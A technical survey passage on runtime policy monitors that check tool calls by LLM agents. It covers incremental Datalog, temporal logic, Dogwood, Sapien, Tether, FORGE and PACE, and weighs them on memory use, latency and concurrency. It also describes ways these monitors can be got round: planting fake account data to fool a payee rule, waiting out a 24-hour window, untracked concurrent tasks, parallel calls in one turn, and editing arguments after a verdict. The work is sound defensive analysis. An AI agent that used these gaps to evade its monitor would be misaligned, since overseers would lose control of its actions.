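| Step | a | b | a ⋈ b | A ⋈ b | a ⋈ B | Change to Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | +ada, +ben | none | none | none | none |
| 2 | +(ada, r) | none | none | none | +(ada, r) | +(ada, r) |
| 3 | +(ben, r) | −ben | −(ben, r) | none | +(ben, r) | none |
| 4 | none | −ada | none | −(ada, r) | none | −(ada, r) |

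At step 3, Ben approves the record in the same update that ends his role. The engine finds two matches that cancel out, the same unnecessary work that the 1993 counting algorithm does. After step 4, the engine still stores both approvals, although neither person is a supervisor anymore, because either might get the role back.

Budiu and Ryzhyk give the time for an incremental join as the product of the sizes of the changes to its two inputs. That is too low when one change matches many stored facts. If Ada has approved 1,000 records, removing her role is a single change, but the engine has to cancel 1,000 matches.

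The distinct operator also needs memory, because it has to store each fact's current weight to detect when the weight becomes positive or stops being positive. Counts and sums are linear, so the engine can update them using only the change to the input. The smallest value in a set is harder to update because if someone withdraws the earliest approval, for example, the engine needs the others to find the new earliest one.

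### Recursion and the order of time

DBSP evaluates a recursive rule as a loop, using a second stream with one value for each iteration. One operator places the input at iteration 0 and nothing at later iterations. A delay feeds each iteration's result into the next, and another operator adds up all the changes when the loop has finished.

A loop built this way performs naive evaluation. Applying the incremental rule inside the loop turns it into semi-naive evaluation. Budiu and Ryzhyk then apply the rule again from one step of the run to the next, so a new event adjusts the changes recorded for each iteration instead of restarting the loop. Each change is now labelled with a step and an iteration, as in differential dataflow. Expanding the join twice would produce nine smaller joins, which they simplify to four.

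The memory for a loop grows with the number of iterations because the engine keeps the changes for each one. Labels need little extra memory because each is normally new in only one iteration. Time may be a bigger problem because, in the worst case, the incremental loop runs as many iterations as the original. For the last event in a tainted chain of 10,000, the engine could run thousands of empty iterations before the one that derives the event's label. Naiad, by contrast, can skip iterations in which nothing changes.

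DBSP also has a simpler model of time. Each step is one update to the database, and inputs must arrive in step order. Differential dataflow can accept a change to step 3 after it has processed step 6, as long as step 3 is still open, and then correct the results for both. Budiu and Ryzhyk acknowledge that this makes differential dataflow more powerful. A monitor loses little with the simpler model, because it has to close step 6 before it can read the verdict on the email, and after that both systems have to assign late facts to a later step.

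### When an engine can forget a fact

An ordinary join in DBSP stores the facts from both inputs for as long as they hold, in case a later change to one input matches an old fact in the other. Budiu and Ryzhyk describe a streaming join that stores only one input and discards each fact from the other after matching it once. A monitor that keeps labels but discards the edges into settled events could use this kind of join.

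A time window also saves memory. Because the clock only moves forward, an event that leaves the past hour never re-enters it, so the engine can delete that event from its stored total. Its memory use then depends on how much happens in an hour, however long the run lasts.

Whether an engine can safely delete old facts depends on the rules. In *Stream Reasoning in Temporal Datalog*, Ronca, Kaminski and colleagues (2017) study this question for a version of Datalog without negation, in which facts carry a time point and rules can refer to a fixed number of steps earlier or later. In one of their examples, which uses temperature sensors in wind turbines, three high readings in a row shut a device down, and any device near it counts as at risk from then on.

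An engine can discard a fact if every future answer would be the same without it, whatever data arrives later. Suppose a query returns shutdowns, and a device shuts down after three consecutive high readings. If a device had a high reading at time 0 and a low one at time 1, the engine can discard both. If both readings were high, the engine must keep them, because a third high reading at time 2 would cause a shutdown.

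This test depends on the facts received so far. An engine could instead decide before the run how long to keep its input facts. A window size s is valid if, in every possible run, the engine can forget all input facts that are at least s steps old. The shutdown query has a valid window of 2. The query about devices at risk has no valid window, because one shutdown long ago can still determine the answer.

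The delay problem concerns facts that haven't arrived yet. A delay d is valid if no later input can change the answers for d steps ago. In the turbine example, a shutdown means the device began malfunctioning two steps earlier, so answers about malfunctions are final only after a delay of 2. A monitor needs a delay of 0 because it has to decide before the action runs. If a policy allows a later event to make an earlier action forbidden, it is useful for an audit but cannot stop the action.

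Finding out what an engine can forget is hard in general:

| Question | Any rules | Rules without recursion |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer for this past step final? | PSPACE-complete | polynomial time |
| Can the engine forget these facts? | undecidable | polynomial time |
| Is this delay valid in every run? | undecidable | co-NEXP-complete |
| Is this window size valid in every run? | undecidable | co-NEXP-complete |

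Undecidable means no algorithm answers the question correctly for every set of rules. PSPACE-complete problems can be solved in polynomial memory, but probably not in polynomial time, and co-NEXP-complete problems take at least exponential time in the worst case. The PSPACE and polynomial results are for a fixed set of rules and describe how the work grows with the data. The results for rules without recursion also hold only under minor restrictions on how those rules are written.

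Recursion makes forgetting undecidable because the engine has to compare two queries, one with the old facts and one without, over every possible future. Ronca and colleagues show that solving this problem would also solve query containment, which asks whether the answers to one Datalog query always include the answers to another and was already known to be undecidable. For rules without recursion, an operator has to find the window and delay only once, before the run begins, so even a slow computation may be acceptable.

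### An hour of approvals and one permanent bit

The 2017 results assume that an engine keeps only input facts. Ronca, Kaminski and colleagues (2018), in *The Window Validity Problem in Rule-Based Stream Reasoning*, let it keep derived facts as well, which avoids much of the difficulty. Take a policy that depends on whether the agent has ever read a secret:

```
HasRead(t)   :- ReadSecret(t).
HasRead(t+1) :- HasRead(t).
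```

If the engine keeps only input facts, no window is valid, because the agent may have read the secret at the first step. If it also keeps derived facts, it can look up HasRead for the previous step and copy it forward. A window of one step is then enough, and the engine stores one bit of information.

The general result covers rules that derive facts only for the present or the future. The radius of such a rule is the number of steps between its conclusion and its earliest condition. An engine that keeps all derived facts can always use the largest radius in the policy as its window. The policy's author can find this number by reading the rules, even when they are recursive.

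"Approved within the last hour" needs more than one bit, because the approval has to expire. With time in minutes, a rule that looks back an hour has a radius of 60. A countdown reduces the radius to 1:

```
Recent(r, 60, t)  :- Approves(p, r, t).
Recent(r, j, t+1) :- Recent(r, i, t), Next(i, j).
```

The Next relation links 60 to 59, 59 to 58 and so on down to 0. Ronca and colleagues use the same technique to lower the warning level of a suspicious computer over time. A program written only for this policy could do the job more simply by storing the time of each record's latest approval and comparing it with the clock.

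Choosing the wrong kind of memory makes the policy unsafe. If the monitor kept the secret in memory for only an hour, the agent could wait and then send the email. If it stored the approval as a permanent bit, an approval from last month would still let the agent open the record.

A window also limits only how far back the engine looks, not how many facts each step contains. In an event graph, a new event may depend on any earlier one, so the engine has to carry the labels of all earlier events forward. After 10,000 events, even a one-step window contains up to 20,000 label facts. The monitor can drop an event's labels only when it is certain that no later event will depend directly on that event. This could happen when a sub-agent finishes, if only its final report reaches other agents and the monitor has already labelled that report.

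The radius may be larger than necessary. In one example of intrusion detection, the radius is 2, but a window of 1 is enough because the rule that looks furthest back adds no answers that the other rules miss. Finding the smallest window is undecidable in general. It becomes decidable if the author fixes all the objects in advance, though it may still take exponential memory. Fixing the objects suits a list of tools or staff roles better than events, which keep arriving.

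### Temporal logic on recorded agent runs

Metric first-order temporal logic combines conditions on data with time limits such as "at least once in the past 24 hours". Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested this logic with MonPoly, an existing monitoring program. They replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC, a collection of attacks in which each call looks harmless but the sequence ends in a harmful one. One of their formulas catches data exports without recent consent:

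```
export(o) AND NOT (ONCE[0,24] consent(o))
```

They ran it on a short log that they had written themselves, with times in hours:

| Hour | Event | Consent still in the window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | consent for object 1 | hour 0 | none needed |
| 12 | export of object 1 | hour 0 | pass |
| 48 | export of object 1 | none | violation |
| 50 | consent for object 1 | hour 50 | none needed |
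| 60 | export of object 1 | hour 50 | pass |

To check this formula, a monitor needs only the latest consent time for each object. A new consent overwrites that time, and an export leaves it unchanged. Another formula detects the third use of a device within six hours, and for this the monitor needs only the times of the previous two uses. If a formula has no time limit, the monitor stores a set of values that can only grow. For example, to check a rule against paying unknown recipients, it must store every payee that has appeared in the account data so far.

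With this memory, the payee rule raised fewer false alarms but also caught fewer attacks. On banking tasks with GPT-4o, a rule that flagged every payment without prior approval caught 79.2% of successful attacks and flagged 44% of harmless runs. The payee rule caught 70% of the attacks and flagged 24% of the harmless runs, though that comparison included only 25 harmless runs. In a set of 700 harmless banking runs with various models, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms.

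However, attackers can write to this memory. Kekatos and colleagues added a line to the text the agent read that looked like an entry in the account data and named the attacker's account. The monitor then treated the account as known in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. They fixed this by having the monitor accept a payee only from the result of a lookup the agent had actually made, which reduced the figure to zero without affecting detection or false alarms. With this fix, the monitor also has to store which result belongs to which lookup.

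These recordings are a poor test of rules about approvals and time. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so "a payment without prior approval" matches every payment in them. Neither AgentDojo nor STAC records the time of each call. Five general rules of this kind flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, but also 29.3% of AgentDojo's harmless runs. Approvals are common where the user takes part in the conversation. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs.

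The logic used in these tests can't express FORGE's taint policy for a run with several agents. The logic has no recursive definitions, so a formula can follow a fixed number of edges in the event graph but not a chain of arbitrary length. A single conversation needs no recursion, because one flag for the whole run is enough.

### Dogwood: time windows and totals for each session

AWS's policy language Dogwood has similar foundations. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains that Dogwood's operators are shorthand for formulas in a subset of metric first-order temporal logic. Dogwood extends Cedar, an AWS language whose rules apply to one request at a time. AWS enforces Dogwood policies in AgentCore, its service for running agents.

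The engine logs each tool call in a session, along with its arguments, its outcome and the identity of whoever made the request. A rule can test whether a matching event occurred within a time window or whether a condition has held since some event, and it can count matching events or sum their values. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if a request to sell the same number of shares of the same stock was approved within the past hour. In another, which resembles the payee rule, the agent may transfer money only to an account whose balance it looked up in the past hour.

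A total over a time window needs more memory than a total since the start of a session. The total since the start is a single number that the engine increases with each payment. A total for the past 24 hours also has to fall when a payment drops out of the window, so the engine must store the amount and time of each payment still in the window.

The result also depends on which events the rule adds up. InfoQ describes an agent that requests three transfers of $2,000 at once under a $5,000 limit. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero and the engine allows all three. If it adds up requests instead, the third request brings the total to $6,000 and is denied.

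AWS limits each time window to 24 hours and each policy to three temporal operators. Each history covers a single session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. A rule against sending email after reading a secret therefore stops working after a day, or sooner if the agent's software starts a new session. Adding or changing a temporal policy ends the open sessions, since the recorded history no longer fits the rules. DRed, by contrast, can update its results when the rules change mid-run.

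Dogwood has the same difficulty with recursive policies as other temporal-logic monitors. Suppose an agent copies a secret to a temporary file, copies that file to another one, and uploads the last copy. A rule has to match each copy with the previous one, so it needs another condition for every step. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) object in *Tether* that monitors that search a history of events can therefore follow data only through a fixed number of steps.

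### Sapien: a position in the policy and the values found so far

For each task, *Sapien* has a language model write a regular expression that describes the permitted sequences of tool calls. It compiles the expression into an automaton, a set of states and the calls that lead from one to another. The policy can name an earlier call and compare later arguments with that call's result. *Sapien* therefore stores configurations, each with an automaton state and the call assigned to each name so far.

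More than one configuration may fit the same history. In one example, the agent has to forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, in either order. Each subtask begins with an inbox search, and the policy doesn't restrict the search terms.

| Call | Configurations afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1. Search for "Bob" | call 1 was the invoice search, or call 1 was the search for Bob's question |
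| 2. Search for "Acme" | invoice from call 1 and question from call 2, or the reverse |
| 3. Forward message 9 | invoice from call 2 and question from call 1 |
| 4. Reply to message 7 | the same, with both subtasks complete |

Before each call, the engine checks whether at least one configuration permits it. When the call returns, the engine advances every configuration that fits and discards the rest. The third call settles which search was which, because message 9 is an Acme invoice only in the results of call 2.

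This state is small for most tasks, but it can grow. Five searches can be matched to five subtasks of this kind in 5! = 120 ways, and the engine would have to track them all until later calls ruled some out. Repeated calls also add to the state. For example, if the agent may forward only emails it has read, the engine keeps a list of every email the agent reads.

Remembering earlier calls makes the policies stricter. *Sapien* tested 949 combinations of AgentDojo task and attack, assuming the attacker already had full control of the agent. Its policies ruled out 93.2% to 95.2% of the attacks, depending on the model, compared with 82.7% to 86.8% for a fixed list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, its policies ruled out 64.6% with one model, compared with 32.4% for the fixed list.

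*Sapien* has no event graph, so it can't express the taint policy for several agents. Its automaton tracks a sequence of calls, and the stored records contain each call's arguments and result but not which events influenced the call. Other recursive policies are possible. For example, if an earlier call returned a table of who vouches for whom, a Python condition could follow the chain to decide whether someone is trusted. But the language model would have to write that recursion, and the condition would recompute the answer from scratch at every check.

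### Tether: one label for each file

Tether monitors command-line agents and stores labels for files and network addresses instead of storing events. Its state has three parts: a label for everything the agent has seen so far (the context label), the agent's privilege level, and a map from each resource to its labels. A file can have separate labels for its content, location and size. Labels are ordered (for example, Public is below Sensitive), and joining two labels gives the least restrictive label that covers both.

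Sistla and colleagues define 11 kinds of action, each with a fixed update. The most important for tracking data are:

- Reading a file joins the file's label to the context label.
- Writing to a file joins the context label to the file's label.
- Copying a file gives the destination the source's label, joined with the location label of the destination's directory. The context label doesn't change, since the agent hasn't seen the content.
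- Deleting a file resets its labels to the lowest value.
- Uploading a file changes no labels.

Take an agent that may upload a status report but not the company's inventory, under a rule that allows uploads of Public files only:

| Action | Report's label before | Verdict | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | allow | Sensitive |
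| Upload the report again | Sensitive | deny | Sensitive |

The two uploads use the same command, and only the stored label distinguishes them. If the agent copies the inventory through several temporary files before uploading it, each copy passes the label on, so the policy covers chains of any length without recursion or a search of the history. Memory use depends on the number of resources. A file the agent has overwritten 10,000 times still has one set of labels, whereas an event graph would contain 10,000 events.

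Tether determines what a command did from its system calls, which don't show exactly how a program used the data. If a script reads one file and then writes to another, Tether assumes that data passed between them. The context label also never goes down in these updates, so after the agent reads one sensitive file, everything it writes becomes Sensitive, even if the content has nothing to do with that file.

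Tether can't express a recursive policy in which a new fact travels along earlier dependencies. Suppose the agent copies the inventory while its label is still Public, and a scanner classifies the original as sensitive an hour later. A Datalog monitor that had stored the copy as an edge could apply this rule to the new fact:

```
Sensitive(y) :- CopiedFrom(y, x), Sensitive(x).
```

It would then mark the copy, and any copies of that copy, before the agent uploaded them. Tether updates labels only when an action occurs and keeps no record of which file came from which, so the copy stays Public and the upload goes through.

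## Holding a proposed action until the verdict is ready

To decide whether an agent may send an email, a monitor has to evaluate the rules as if the email were about to go out. The facts about the email are hypothetical until the verdict, and the monitor must remove them if it refuses the email. For example, FORGE's retail policy forbids further changes to an order once an agent has cancelled it or changed its items, but failed attempts don't count. If the monitor left a refused cancellation in the history as though it had happened, it would wrongly block every later change to that order.

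### Rolling back or using a temporary layer

A monitor can insert the tentative facts directly into the materialisation and roll them back if it refuses the action. Or it can keep the history in one layer and evaluate the action in a temporary layer above it. Suppose again that the history ends with v5 and the agent asks to send the email v6.

| | Insert and roll back | Temporary layer |
|---|---|---|
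| Proposal | Edge(v5, v6) and ExternalEmail(v6) enter the history | The same two facts enter the layer |
| Evaluation | Three matches add Tainted(v6), HasSecret(v6) and Deny(v6) to the materialisation | Three matches add the same facts to the layer |
| If refused | Withdraw two input facts and delete three derived facts | Discard the layer |
| If allowed | Keep the facts | Move the facts into the history |

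The temporary layer needs its own versions of the rules:

```
TryTainted(a)   :- NewEdge(x, a), Tainted(x).
TryHasSecret(a) :- NewEdge(x, a), HasSecret(x).
TryDeny(a)      :- NewEmail(a), TryTainted(a), TryHasSecret(a).
```

Tainted and HasSecret appear only to the right of the `:-`, so these rules can read the history but not change it. Refusing v6 therefore requires no deletions from the history. The monitor still needs counting or DRed to handle revoked approvals and cleared documents.

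Rolling back a proposed action takes about as much work as inserting it. At the end of a dense run of 1,000 events, the evaluator follows 999 edges to label the action and 999 again to withdraw the labels. Differential dataflow inserts the five facts about v6 as +1 changes and removes them as −1 changes. DDlog returns results only when a transaction commits, so a monitor would have to commit the facts about the email to get the verdict that it is forbidden, then withdraw them in a second transaction.

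This extra work is small if refusals are rare. Palumbo and colleagues ran FORGE on 1,968 simulated customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and it refused 246 calls, or one for every eight conversations. Safety is a better reason to prefer the temporary layer, because with rollback, other checks may read the materialisation while it contains the tentative facts. Suppose one agent proposes to record an approval for a medical record, and a second agent asks to open that record at the same moment. The monitor could allow the second request because of an approval that it is about to refuse. A monitor that uses rollback would have to check one action at a time to prevent this. With temporary layers, several checks can share one history without reading each other's tentative facts.

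An undo log, which lists every fact the evaluator adds or removes, makes rollback simpler. The monitor goes through the log backward and reverses each change. This works as long as nothing else has changed. If a scanner reports Untrusted(v2) while v6 is on hold, the evaluator may derive further facts from both the old and the tentative ones, and reversing only the changes for v6 may no longer give the right result.

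Three rules are enough for v6 because no earlier event depends on it. Other actions can affect conclusions about the past. Suppose an agent proposes a call that would make Ada vouch for Cy, who already vouches for several others. The temporary layer then has to follow those links too:

```
TryTrusted(q) :- NewVouches(p, q), Trusted(p).
TryTrusted(q) :- Vouches(p, q), TryTrusted(p).
```

This is semi-naive evaluation with the delta kept separate from the history instead of merged into it. If an action removes something, such as a call to revoke an approval, the layer also has to mark some stored facts as absent, for example by giving them a weight of −1 as DBSP does. The rules then have to run on the sum of both layers.

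*PACE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) describes a monitor with the same structure, though it uses graph searches and permission checks instead of Datalog. The monitor bases each decision on the edges already committed to the history and those of the action under review, leaving out refused and cancelled proposals. The underlying record only grows. When the monitor finds an unsafe path through the graph, it looks for a minimum cut among the proposed edges only, since it cannot change a past call.

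PACE also freezes a call's arguments before checking the call. Otherwise, an agent could propose to email a harmless file, then change the file's contents after the verdict but before sending it. PACE stores each argument either as a copy or as a reference to a fixed version, and its later stages read only what it stored. If it can do neither, it refuses the call.

The same risk arises if the monitor edits a call to make it acceptable, because the edited call is a new hypothesis. On eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in another 14. But Li and colleagues tested a configuration that could apply certain repairs after the check and send the result without checking it again. It could also restore some calls that one of its two checks had blocked. They did not test the stricter configuration, to which their guarantees apply.

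### What remains after a refusal

The seven-event run treats the agent's request and the sending of the email as a single event, v6. This is convenient, but only the sending was hypothetical. The request happened whatever the verdict, and it stays in the agent's context. If the monitor dropped v6 entirely, the agent's next message would lose both labels, because in the simplified chain it depends on v6 alone.

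FORGE separates the model's message requesting a call from the description of that call. The message is an event in the graph, and the fact Current(id) points to it. The description arrives as part of the query to the policy engine. FORGE records a tool's result only after the tool has run, so a refused call never has a recorded result. This design is similar to the temporary layer.

One of the FORGE case studies shows why the request has to remain in the record. The researchers divided a personal assistant, built on the agent framework OpenClaw, into four agents with separate memories. The agent that dealt with the user's manager asked the personal agent when the user, Alex, was free. The first draft of the reply mentioned doctor's appointments and dinner with Alex's parents, so the monitor blocked it. The model then received only the rejected draft and the reason for the refusal, and replied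 with just the free times. Because the second reply was made from the blocked draft, a record without that draft would lose the connection between them.

The researchers have also released SASY, software based on this work. According to SASY's *How Enforcement Works*, its dependency graph includes every tool call, policy decision and result, so readers can later tell refused calls from completed ones. The policy must make the same distinction. A payment limit should count completed payments, while a rule for detecting repeated attacks might count refused calls.

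### Limiting evaluation to one question

So far the evaluator has derived labels for every event. But the monitor's question concerns one action, and only events in that action's backward slice can affect the labels on it. The magic-sets rewriting changes a Datalog program so that an ordinary evaluator derives only facts that could matter to a given question. For the question Tainted(v6), the rewritten taint rules are:

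```
Need(v6).
Need(x)    :- Edge(x, y), Need(y).
Tainted(x) :- Need(x), Untrusted(x).
Tainted(y) :- Need(y), Edge(x, y), Tainted(x).
```

Need is the magic set, which contains the events whose taint the evaluator needs to determine. The evaluator starts with v6, and the second line adds v5, then v4, and so on back to v0. The last two lines are the original taint rules with one extra condition, which keeps them from labelling events outside the set. They yield Tainted(v3), Tainted(v4), Tainted(v5) and Tainted(v6), as before.

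On the seven-event run, the rewriting adds work. The evaluator makes six matches to fill the set and four to derive the labels, whereas the original rules required only the four. Every event lies in the backward slice of v6, so the rewritten rules skip none of them. If these seven events were part of a run of 10,000 in which other agents had read untrusted web pages that did not influence v6, the original rules might label thousands of unrelated events. The rewritten rules would still require only ten matches, provided that the engine indexes edges by endpoint.

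The saving for rules about pairs depends on how the author wrote the recursion. These are the two versions of Depends from earlier:

```
Depends(z, x) :- Edge(y, z), Depends(y, x).
Depends(z, x) :- Edge(x, y), Depends(z, y).
```

Suppose we query what the last event in a chain of 10,000 depends on. The upper rule requires the slice of the event before it, which requires the slice of the event before that, and the evaluator therefore derives all 49,995,000 pairs. The lower rule's recursive condition is about the same event z, so the evaluator derives only the 9,999 pairs for the last event. The upper rule was better for updating a stored closure, so an author has to know how the engine will evaluate a policy before choosing a rule.

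Some of FORGE's policies include hand-written conditions that limit the search. The scan policy for coding agents, for example, uses the condition CurrentDepends to count only scans on which the current action depends.

Negation complicates the rewriting. A rule that fills the magic set may copy a "not" from the original rule, which can make a relation in a lower layer depend on one in a higher layer, so that the program is no longer stratified. The engine can avoid this by leaving the negated condition out of that rule. The set then contains some events that the evaluator didn't need to examine, but the verdict is the same.

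Tabling gets a similar result by working backward from the question, as Prolog does. The evaluator stores each question and its answer in a table. To answer Tainted(v6), it follows the edges into v6 backward and evaluates the same question for v5, then v4, then v3. Since v3 is untrusted, the answer is yes, and the evaluator can stop without checking v2, v1 or v0. The questions in the table serve the same purpose as the facts in Need.

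Without the table, the evaluator would repeat the same query on every path. A fully dense graph of 100 events has 2^98 paths from the first event to the last, or about 3 × 10^29, and the evaluator would follow all of them if it found no taint. With the table, it queries each event at most once. The table also prevents loops like the one between Ada and Ben, as the list of checked facts does in B/F.

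Stopping early helps mainly with denials. To allow an external email, the evaluator must examine the whole backward slice to show that at least one of the two labels is absent. But most calls aren't external emails. If the evaluator first tests whether a call is an external email, it doesn't need to check labels when an agent reads a file or looks up an order.

### When questions repeat

Answering one question at a time takes less work than a full materialisation when questions are rare and slices are small, but this advantage disappears as the agent asks more questions. In an example run, ten agents never exchange messages. Each produces 1,000 events, and each event depends on all of that agent's earlier ones. The table shows the number of edge visits over the whole run, assuming each question follows every edge in its slice once.

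| Questions during the run | Answering each from scratch | Updating labels as events arrive |
|---|---|---|
| One, at the end of one agent's work | 499,500 | 4,995,000 |
| One at the end of each agent's work | 4,995,000 | 4,995,000 |
| One at every second event of every agent | 834,582,500 | 4,995,000 |

With one question in total, backward evaluation does a tenth of the work of updating, because it skips the other nine agents. With one question per agent, the two methods do the same amount of work. With a question at every second event, backward evaluation does 167 times as much work as updating. In a single long conversation, it has no advantage even for one question, because the backward slice is the entire history.

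A tabling engine can avoid most of the repetition by keeping its tables between queries. If the table already contains the answer for v5, the evaluator needs only the edge from v5 to v6. The table is then a partial materialisation, containing only the answers that queries have required. If an agent never attempts a restricted action, the evaluator doesn't need to compute any labels for it.

However, stored tables have to stay correct. If a scanner reports late that a document is untrusted, every stored "yes" about taint still holds, but any "no" for an event downstream of the document may now be wrong. The engine must either find and correct those answers, which requires incremental maintenance, or discard the whole table, which is reasonable if late reports are rare.

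### From one incremental engine to a pool of workers

FORGE has moved away from incremental evaluation. The February 2026 version, then called PCAS, compiled policies to Differential Datalog, the language of the DDlog engine. An early page of the software's documentation, Policy Compiler's *Introduction*, gives incremental policy checks as its purpose.

In the October 2026 version, the policy engine is a pool of workers, each with an evaluator derived from Soufflé and its own in-memory copy of the event graph. The released software also uses Soufflé's language. SASY's *Enforce Policy on Claude Code* describes a plugin that checks the coding agent's tool calls against a Soufflé policy. Incremental evaluation is now listed as future work.

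Palumbo and colleagues don't explain why they changed engines, and their reasons for choosing Datalog apply to both DDlog and Soufflé. Datalog supports recursion and guarantees termination. It also lets reviewers analyse a policy before anyone uses it, for example to find one rule that allows an action and another that denies it.

The change affects how the monitor must synchronise its work. A single DDlog program handles one transaction at a time, so each check takes into account every update committed before it. Workers with separate copies can fall behind, so one that hasn't yet received the sensitive file could allow the email.

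### How FORGE holds a call

FORGE changes the code of the agent framework, the software that runs the model and its tools, and leaves the agent's own code alone. It replaces the function that starts tools with a wrapper. When the agent asks for a tool, the wrapper goes through these steps:

1. Find the message that asked for the call, either from an identifier attached to the call or from the surrounding execution context.
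2. Build a description of the action from the tool's name, the arguments, the calling agent and that message.
3. Get the sequence number at which the action's whole backward slice is in the record.
4. Attach a credential, such as a certificate or an API key, for the user or agent behind the call.
5. Send all this to the policy engine and wait.
6. If the verdict is allow, run the original tool and return its result. Otherwise, return the reasons for the denial.

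The policy engine verifies the credential itself, so the agent's software cannot invent an identity. A denial reaches the agent as a tool error would and includes a suggestion, such as running a security scan before publishing. Only the held call waits while other agents and unrelated tools keep running.

A separate wrapper around functions that produce messages keeps the record up to date. It identifies the input messages, runs the original function, gives each new message an identifier, and records that message with an edge from every input before returning. A file's contents are therefore in the graph before the agent can act on them.

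The sequence numbers connect the record to the workers. Each update to the graph gets the next number, and each worker tracks the highest number it has processed. Suppose update 0 adds v0, update 1 adds v1, and so on. When the agent asks to send the email, the wrapper attaches the number 6.

| | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| Latest update processed | 6 | 4 |
| Labels it would find for v6 | Tainted, HasSecret | none |
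| Verdict without waiting | deny | allow |
| Verdict with the number 6 attached | deny at once | deny, after processing updates 5 and 6 |

Worker B has no record of v5 or of the edges leading to v6, so it would allow the email. The number makes it wait until both updates arrive. Timely dataflow's progress signals serve a similar purpose inside one engine. FORGE's wait is usually brief, as the median check took under a millisecond in its tests.

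The number is a minimum, so a worker may have processed later updates too. These don't change the backward slice, which excludes later events. But a rule that reads facts outside the slice, such as a spending total for all agents, could give different answers on two workers that have both reached the required number. Such a rule must be evaluated at the exact state at which the monitor should decide.

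The number of calls the monitor holds depends on the installation. The October 2026 release of SASY's Python client leaves checks on web requests off by default. If the client cannot instrument a framework, it skips that framework with a warning, unless the developer has marked it as required. Developers who call the client directly must record the dependencies between messages themselves. If they omit an edge, the worker cannot detect that it is missing and will not wait for it.

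### Messages that have no number yet

The protocol depends on FORGE recording a function's messages before they can be used. It therefore fails when a function starts its own concurrent tasks, because one task can pass a message to another before the function returns. Palumbo and colleagues warn about this case.

Suppose an agent calls a research function that starts two tasks. The first reads the vendor's document, and the second writes emails.

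| Time | Inside the function | In FORGE's graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both tasks start | The call to the function |
| 2 | The first task reads the vendor's document and passes the text on | No change |
| 3 | The second task, which already has a sensitive file, asks to send an email | No change |
| 4 | The monitor finds no untrusted source and allows the email | No change |
| 5 | The function returns | The vendor's text and the other messages appear |

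Even if every worker is up to date at time 3, the vendor's text has no sequence number yet, so no worker can wait for it.

Waiting for the function to finish would cause a deadlock here, because the function waits for its second task, the task waits for a verdict, and the verdict would wait for the function. A developer can avoid this by instrumenting the tasks so that FORGE records each message before one task passes it to the other. Until the tasks are instrumented, the monitor could refuse any restricted action from inside such a function as a precaution.

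### Two calls in the same turn

Language models often request several tool calls in one message. In FORGE's customer-service tests, about 34% of the airline agent's tool-using turns and 20% of the retail agent's contained more than one call. The benchmark's instructions forbid this, but neither its scoring nor the Datalog policies in the test enforced the rule.

A customer wants to return a lamp and exchange a keyboard from the same delivered order, and confirms both. Under FORGE's retail policy, a successful return or exchange locks the order against further changes, so either call is allowed alone, but the second is forbidden once the first has succeeded. Suppose the agent requests both at once.

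| Step | Checking both against the same history | Checking them in order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The order is unlocked, so the monitor allows the return | The order is unlocked, so the monitor allows the return |
| 2 | The return is still running, so the order is unlocked and the monitor allows the exchange | The monitor holds the exchange |
| 3 | Both calls run, and together they break the rule | The return succeeds and locks the order |
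| 4 | | The monitor checks the exchange and denies it |

Sequence numbers don't prevent the error in the middle column. Both calls come from the same message, so they have the same backward slice, and a worker that is ready for one is ready for the other. Palumbo and colleagues give no rule for ordering parallel calls.

The monitor has to order the two calls and judge the second as if the first were already in the history. It also has to record the first call as pending when it releases that call. Li and colleagues give the history a version number that goes up whenever a committed edge, a label or a stored value changes, and a monitor could use such a number to detect an out-of-date verdict. But if the number went up only when a tool returned, a second call could still pass the check while the first was running.

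The monitor doesn't always have to wait for the first call to finish. It can evaluate the second call in two temporary layers, one in which the pending return succeeds and one in which it fails. If both layers give the same verdict, the monitor can act on it immediately. For example, a request to look up the price of another lamp gets the same verdict either way. The verdict on the exchange depends on the outcome of the return, so the monitor holds the exchange until the return succeeds or fails.

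The exchange doesn't depend on the result of the return in the usual sense, because the model wrote both requests before either ran. If the policy checks for the lock only in the exchange's backward slice, it will miss the return even after the return has entered the event graph. The monitor must either add an edge from the result of the return to the exchange or store the lock as a separate fact about the order.

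For some pairs of calls, the monitor can allow both only if it processes them in the right sequence. For example, changing the items in an order locks it, but changing the address doesn't. If the monitor processes the address change first, it can allow both. If it processes the item change first, it has to refuse the address change, and the new items go to the old address with no way for the agent to correct it. In 1,368 retail conversations without FORGE, the agents made eight address changes after an item change in the same turn and three more in a later turn. All 11 broke the rule, but nine still received full marks because the scoring was based mostly on the final state of the order.

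The monitor doesn't need to order every pair of calls that an agent proposes in one message. Suppose an agent that has read the vendor's document asks to open a sensitive file and to email an outside address. The agent wrote the email before the file was opened, so the email can't contain anything from the file. An edge from the file's contents to the email would make the monitor block the email for no reason. But if one call copies the company's inventory over a report and the other uploads that report, the upload reads the report only when it runs, so the monitor must hold the upload until the copy is complete and the report has its new label.

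A tool call can also end without a clear result. If the return times out, the shop may or may not have processed it. PACE records such calls as a separate kind of entry. The safe assumption depends on the rule. For the lock, the monitor should treat the return as processed, but it should treat an approval that timed out as not given.

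## How much delay the check adds

An agent that asks to send an email waits for more than the evaluation of the rules. For the email v6, the delay has five parts:

| Part | What happens for v6 | What makes it long |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The wrapper stores the file's contents, v5, before the model can read them | Many input messages, slow storage |
| Catching up | The worker processes every update up to v5 | A burst of events from other agents |
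| Evaluation | The worker derives the labels and Deny(v6) | A long backward slice, a withdrawn fact, a rule that calls a language model |
| Transport | The request and the verdict travel between agent and monitor | Distance, a proxy, logging |
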